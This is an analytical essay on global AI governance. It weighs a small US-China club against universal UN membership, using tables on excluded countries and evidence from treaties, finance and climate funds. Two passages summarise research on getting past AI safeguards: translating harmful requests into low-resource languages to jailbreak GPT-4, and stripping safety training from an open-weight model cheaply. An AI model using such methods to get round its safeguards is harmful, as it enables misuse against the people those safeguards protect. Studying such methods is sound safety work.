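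Supporters reply that the core could actively recruit other states. The two powers and the countries that supply them control most of the chips an outsider would need, and they could offer computing power, models or a share of the profits to governments that accepted the rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew this way, by offering members help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty entered into force in 1970 with fewer than fifty parties. It now has about 190.

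But France and China joined that treaty only in 1992, after they had built the arsenals they wanted, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. An AI agreement would have a few years, rather than a quarter of a century, to recruit the countries that mattered next. It would therefore need its terms for new members ready on the day it entered into force. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would be among the first to approach because of their place in the chip supply chain.

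## What is lost when most countries have no vote?

If the United States and China wrote a rule on frontier AI and let other countries join later, about 190 governments would have to accept or reject terms they had no part in choosing. Supporters of universal membership object that this would be unfair to people who bear the risks of AI without any say over them. They also doubt that it would work, because governments might not enforce a rule they had not helped to write, and developers might move to countries that had not adopted it.

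### How many countries are missing

The best-known count comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisers looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none:

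| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89 per cent |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81 per cent |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76 per cent |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4 per cent |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0 per cent |

The count of 118 excluded countries makes exclusion look somewhat worse than it was, because the advisers left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every country had a chance to shape. Most of the seven initiatives they did count were soft law, so the 118 countries had missed few legally binding decisions.

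The number of countries outside every initiative has since fallen. AFP's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed the statement from a February 2026 summit in New Delhi. If all 86 are UN members, adding that summit to the list leaves at most 107 countries outside.

Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the UN's July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true. The Dialogue had 163 countries attending, so only 52 would have had earlier experience, but at least 56 of the New Delhi signatories must have been at the Dialogue. Guterres may have meant something narrower by "discussion".

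### The argument from consent

An attack on the world's banks or a disease designed with AI would spread beyond the country where a company trained the model. People in Kenya or Peru can't vote in American elections and have even less influence over the Chinese government. If their governments have no place in an international body, they bear the risk but can't refuse it or ask for anything in return. When Guterres opened the Geneva Dialogue, he called AI an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Eleven days later, in Shanghai, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)).

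The benefits may be just as uneven. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, cites estimates that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of this reaching the Global South. More than four fifths of the world's people would then get 11 per cent of the gain. The larger figure dates from a 2017 forecast, so the amounts mean little now, but few economists expect the gains to spread evenly without help.

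Many governments make the same case. The Group of 77 and China told the Dialogue that AI governance could not succeed if "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in New Delhi that no other forum could replace the UN's universality, as ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026) reported. Malaysia's foreign minister said the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. South Africa asked for an African role in research and governance. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country that buys access to a model to have the right to cut it off in an emergency.

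However, giving each government a vote is very different from giving each person one. The 65 smallest UN members together have only about 1 per cent of the world's population, but they could block a two-thirds decision. Some governments that ask for a say in AI give their own citizens very little say in how they are governed.

Excluded countries do not all want the same thing. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) treats Pacific and Caribbean island states as a separate type, with different capabilities from other developing countries. Speaking through blocs can hide such differences. At the Dialogue, Uruguay delivered the Group of 77's statement, which did not mention human rights, although Uruguay's own statement did (EJIL:Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026).

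### Costs that fall on outsiders

Financial regulation gives some idea of what can happen to countries without a seat. No developing country sat on the committee that wrote the first Basel accord, so none could object there to its rules on loans to banks outside the OECD. In calculating how much capital a lender needed, such a loan counted in full if it ran for more than a year, but at only a fifth of its value if it was shorter. Banks therefore needed much less capital for short loans to developing countries, which they could withdraw quickly in a panic. Critics argue that this contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when foreign banks refused to renew loans to countries such as Thailand and Indonesia, although fixed exchange rates and weak local supervision probably mattered more.

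Rules against money laundering have had a similar side effect. Large banks closed many of the accounts that smaller foreign banks use to send payments abroad, partly for fear of fines. By the Bank for International Settlements' count, the number of banks providing these services fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Caribbean countries were among the worst affected. Barbados, which takes part in the Financial Action Task Force only through a regional body, was on the task force's grey list from 2020 to 2024, so Mottley's complaint about small states has some basis in experience.

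An AI club could unintentionally harm outsiders by not testing models in their languages. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel found in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Weak safeguards in these languages can endanger the club's members too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated dangerous requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got around GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. They used an ordinary translation service, so an attacker would not need to speak any of the languages.

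### Do states comply less with rules they did not write?

People seem to follow rules more willingly when they have helped choose them. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner. Groups then voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer randomly either applied the result or imposed its own choice. The fine raised cooperation 40 per cent more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had.

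*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) found a similar effect on attitudes in a field experiment across 49 Indonesian villages, which chose development projects either by direct vote or at meetings of local representatives. Villagers who voted directly were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute, even though the two methods produced largely similar projects.

The evidence about governments is weaker. Countries that stayed out of the negotiations on UN human rights treaties and joined later tended to have worse practices afterwards than countries that had taken part. This may be partly because diplomats who help write a text go home and argue for it. But a government that skips human rights talks may also care less about human rights to begin with, and nobody can assign governments to negotiations at random. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005)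 found a similar problem with an IMF rule against currency restrictions. Countries that had accepted the rule seemed to comply because they had signed, but most of that effect disappeared once von Stein accounted for their reasons for signing.

Countries have also followed rules that others wrote. The two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a handful of the countries that joined are known to have sought nuclear weapons while they were members. Members gained help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours were not seeking nuclear weapons.

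Such benefits may matter more to countries than helping to write the rules. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied which countries joined more than 200 environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with very specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement did not deter them, and offers of assistance attracted considerably more members. Joining is easier than complying, so these results don't settle the question, but they support offering countries without a vote computing power or models in return for accepting a strict rule.

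Trying to please every participant can also produce an agreement that requires nothing. Bernauer and colleagues quote an earlier study's example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. The plan won consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

This evidence shows at most that excluding a country probably makes its cooperation somewhat less reliable. No study shows that exclusion makes a rule unworkable, and none has tested this for AI rules.

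### Can developers move out of reach?

The UN's advisers warn of a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules. This danger has been modest in older industries. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed research on whether polluting companies leave countries with strict rules. They found that strict rules had small effects on where companies built plants, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy. Transport costs, skilled workers and nearby customers mattered much more.

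Computing can move to another country faster than a steelworks can. In mid-2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses of specialised chips. The University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40 per cent to almost nothing within about two months. By August the American share had roughly doubled, to 35 per cent, and Kazakhstan had 18 per cent. Secret mining then brought China's share back up to about a fifth by early 2022.

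A frontier developer has thousands of employees and far larger data centres, so it could not leave as quickly. But its staff could train a model on computers in another country without moving there. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They trained models there on rented servers with advanced American chips, which export controls kept them from buying at home.

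No frontier developer appears to have moved abroad to escape a safety rule, although there have been few such rules. If one tried, a club would not need all 193 UN members to stop it. In 2025 Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. But the club would need some countries that existing clubs leave out, such as Malaysia, which is not in the G7, the G20 or the OECD.

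### A late rule or an empty vote

A universal rule would have to be much better than a club's to make up for a later start. Suppose a club could begin testing in two years and cover 90 per cent of frontier training, while a universal treaty would take five years and cover all of it. Over ten years:

club: 8 years × 0.9 = 7.2 years of full coverage

universal treaty: 5 years × 1.0 = 5 years of full coverage

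The club would still do better than the universal treaty unless resentment at exclusion reduced compliance by more than 30 per cent. This calculation treats every gap in coverage as equally serious, but a single developer outside the rules could cause a disaster. It also assumes that the universal treaty will take effect, which may not happen. Countries with poor cyber defences and weak health systems may have the most to lose from waiting, even if waiting gets them a vote.

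Slow bodies can lose legitimacy too. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) gave people in four countries descriptions of international bodies that varied in how they took decisions and what they achieved. Both affected people's confidence in the bodies. A forum that consulted every country could therefore still lose confidence if it failed to protect people.

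A vote may also bring little influence. The trade system that preceded the WTO worked by consensus, but *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) describes how the United States and the European Community got around this. They left the old agreement and joined a new one that included rules on patents and services. Developing countries had to accept all of the new agreement or lose their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

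Rich states can buy votes as well. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that a developing country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent when it held one of the council's temporary seats. A seat clearly benefits the countries that hold one, though extra aid is perhaps not the benefit that supporters of wider membership have in mind.

AI forums have had similar problems. Brazil argued for UN leadership at the New Delhi summit, but Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* reports that this had little effect. The final statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. A study by the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and France's development agency, covered by iAfrica (2026), found that African countries had become much better at regulating AI without gaining meaningful influence over global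 rules.

Small countries do sometimes change a result. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, island states and their allies won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, which several large emitters had resisted. Having a seat gave the islands the opportunity, but they also needed expertise to use it, and they had spent years preparing the scientific case and recruiting partners. The goal did not oblige any particular country to cut its emissions, but it has shaped national targets since.

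### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken another argument against universal membership, which is that few countries can train a frontier model and the rest therefore have nothing to regulate. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It also found that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier.

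The safeguards in a downloaded model are easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Open models are also likely to spread widely in poorer countries. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the Dialogue that open models offered the Global South a path suited to local needs. He added that these countries generally lack the capacity to test and audit AI systems.

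The number of countries a rule needs therefore depends on what it regulates:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models before release | Frontier developers | A few |
| Do not publish the weights of a dangerous model | Developers at or near the frontier | A few now, more each year |
| Keep large training runs under supervision | Owners of AI data centres | About thirty |
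| Report serious incidents | Companies and public services that use AI | Nearly all |
| Investigate and punish misuse | Police and courts | Nearly all |

The first two rules matter most for open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A small group could write both without waiting for a universal treaty. But if one developer publishes a dangerous model anyway, every country needs laws against misuse and officials who can enforce them. Governments that had no part in the earlier decision would have to deal with its results.

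### Small bodies with many voices

An AI body could give regions or interest groups seats on a small board, as a middle course between a plenary of 193 states and a private meeting of the powerful. Two international funds have tried this, with very different results.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria divides its board's votes equally between donors on one side and recipient governments and charities on the other. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes on each side. The fund began work in January 2002 and approved its first grants that April.

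The Green Climate Fund also divides its board equally, with twelve members each from developed and developing countries, but for years it could decide only by consensus. Governments agreed to create the fund in 2010, and it approved its first projects in November 2015. In July 2018 a board meeting broke down without approving any projects, and the executive director resigned. A year later the board allowed itself to decide by a four-fifths vote when consensus failed. Climate finance was more divisive than medicine, but the voting rule probably explains part of the difference. Both funds hand out money, which is easier than imposing duties.

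Having only a few rotating seats can also leave many countries out. The UN Security Council divides ten temporary seats among different regions. These seats carry no veto, and about 60 UN members have never held one.

Consultative groups, such as the regional groups the Financial Stability Board created in 2011, are quicker to set up because they don't change who decides. Consultation has occasionally changed a rule. After complaints that bank capital requirements were making it harder to finance trade with poor countries, the Basel Committee relaxed two of them in October 2011, less than a year after publishing Basel III. But the G20 and the World Bank supported the complaints, and the committee was free to ignore them.

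Small drafting groups give outsiders more power if the full membership must approve the text. In 2013 the General Assembly set up a group with 30 seats to draft the Sustainable Development Goals. So many countries wanted to join that 70 of them shared the seats, usually in twos and threes. India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had one seat between them, and Iran, Japan and Nepal had another. Sharing seats made it harder for the usual blocs to read out prepared positions. Any other UN member could also attend and speak.

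The UN working group on the Sustainable Development Goals finished in 16 months, and the General Assembly adopted its goals almost unchanged in September 2015. The leaders who drafted the Copenhagen climate accord had much less success getting it through their plenary, perhaps because other governments had not chosen them. But the goals are not binding, and the working group reached agreement partly by including nearly everything its members wanted, ending up with 17 goals and 169 targets.

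The most common proposal for AI is a universal forum that sets aims and a small body that writes the technical rules. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism worked this way. It let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. All parties to the protocol set its general rules, while a board of ten approved the methods for measuring each project's emissions cuts. Each of the five UN regions had a seat on the board, and so did the small island states.

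The board worked quickly, registering its first project in November 2004, before the protocol had entered into force, and more than 7,000 others after that. But a 2016 study by Germany's Öko-Institut judged that 85 per cent of the projects it covered were unlikely to have produced the extra savings claimed for them. The projects' developers supplied most of the evidence and paid the auditors who checked it. An AI board that relied on companies' own safety tests could easily make the same mistake, however fairly its members shared out the seats.

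The UN already has a universal forum and a scientific panel, but no small body that can write rules. Singapore has suggested a framework convention and a dedicated AI institution, which could fill that gap. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a common framework for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A year might be enough for soft law assigning technical work to a small board, but a treaty giving that board binding powers would normally take much longer. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China to accept such a treaty.
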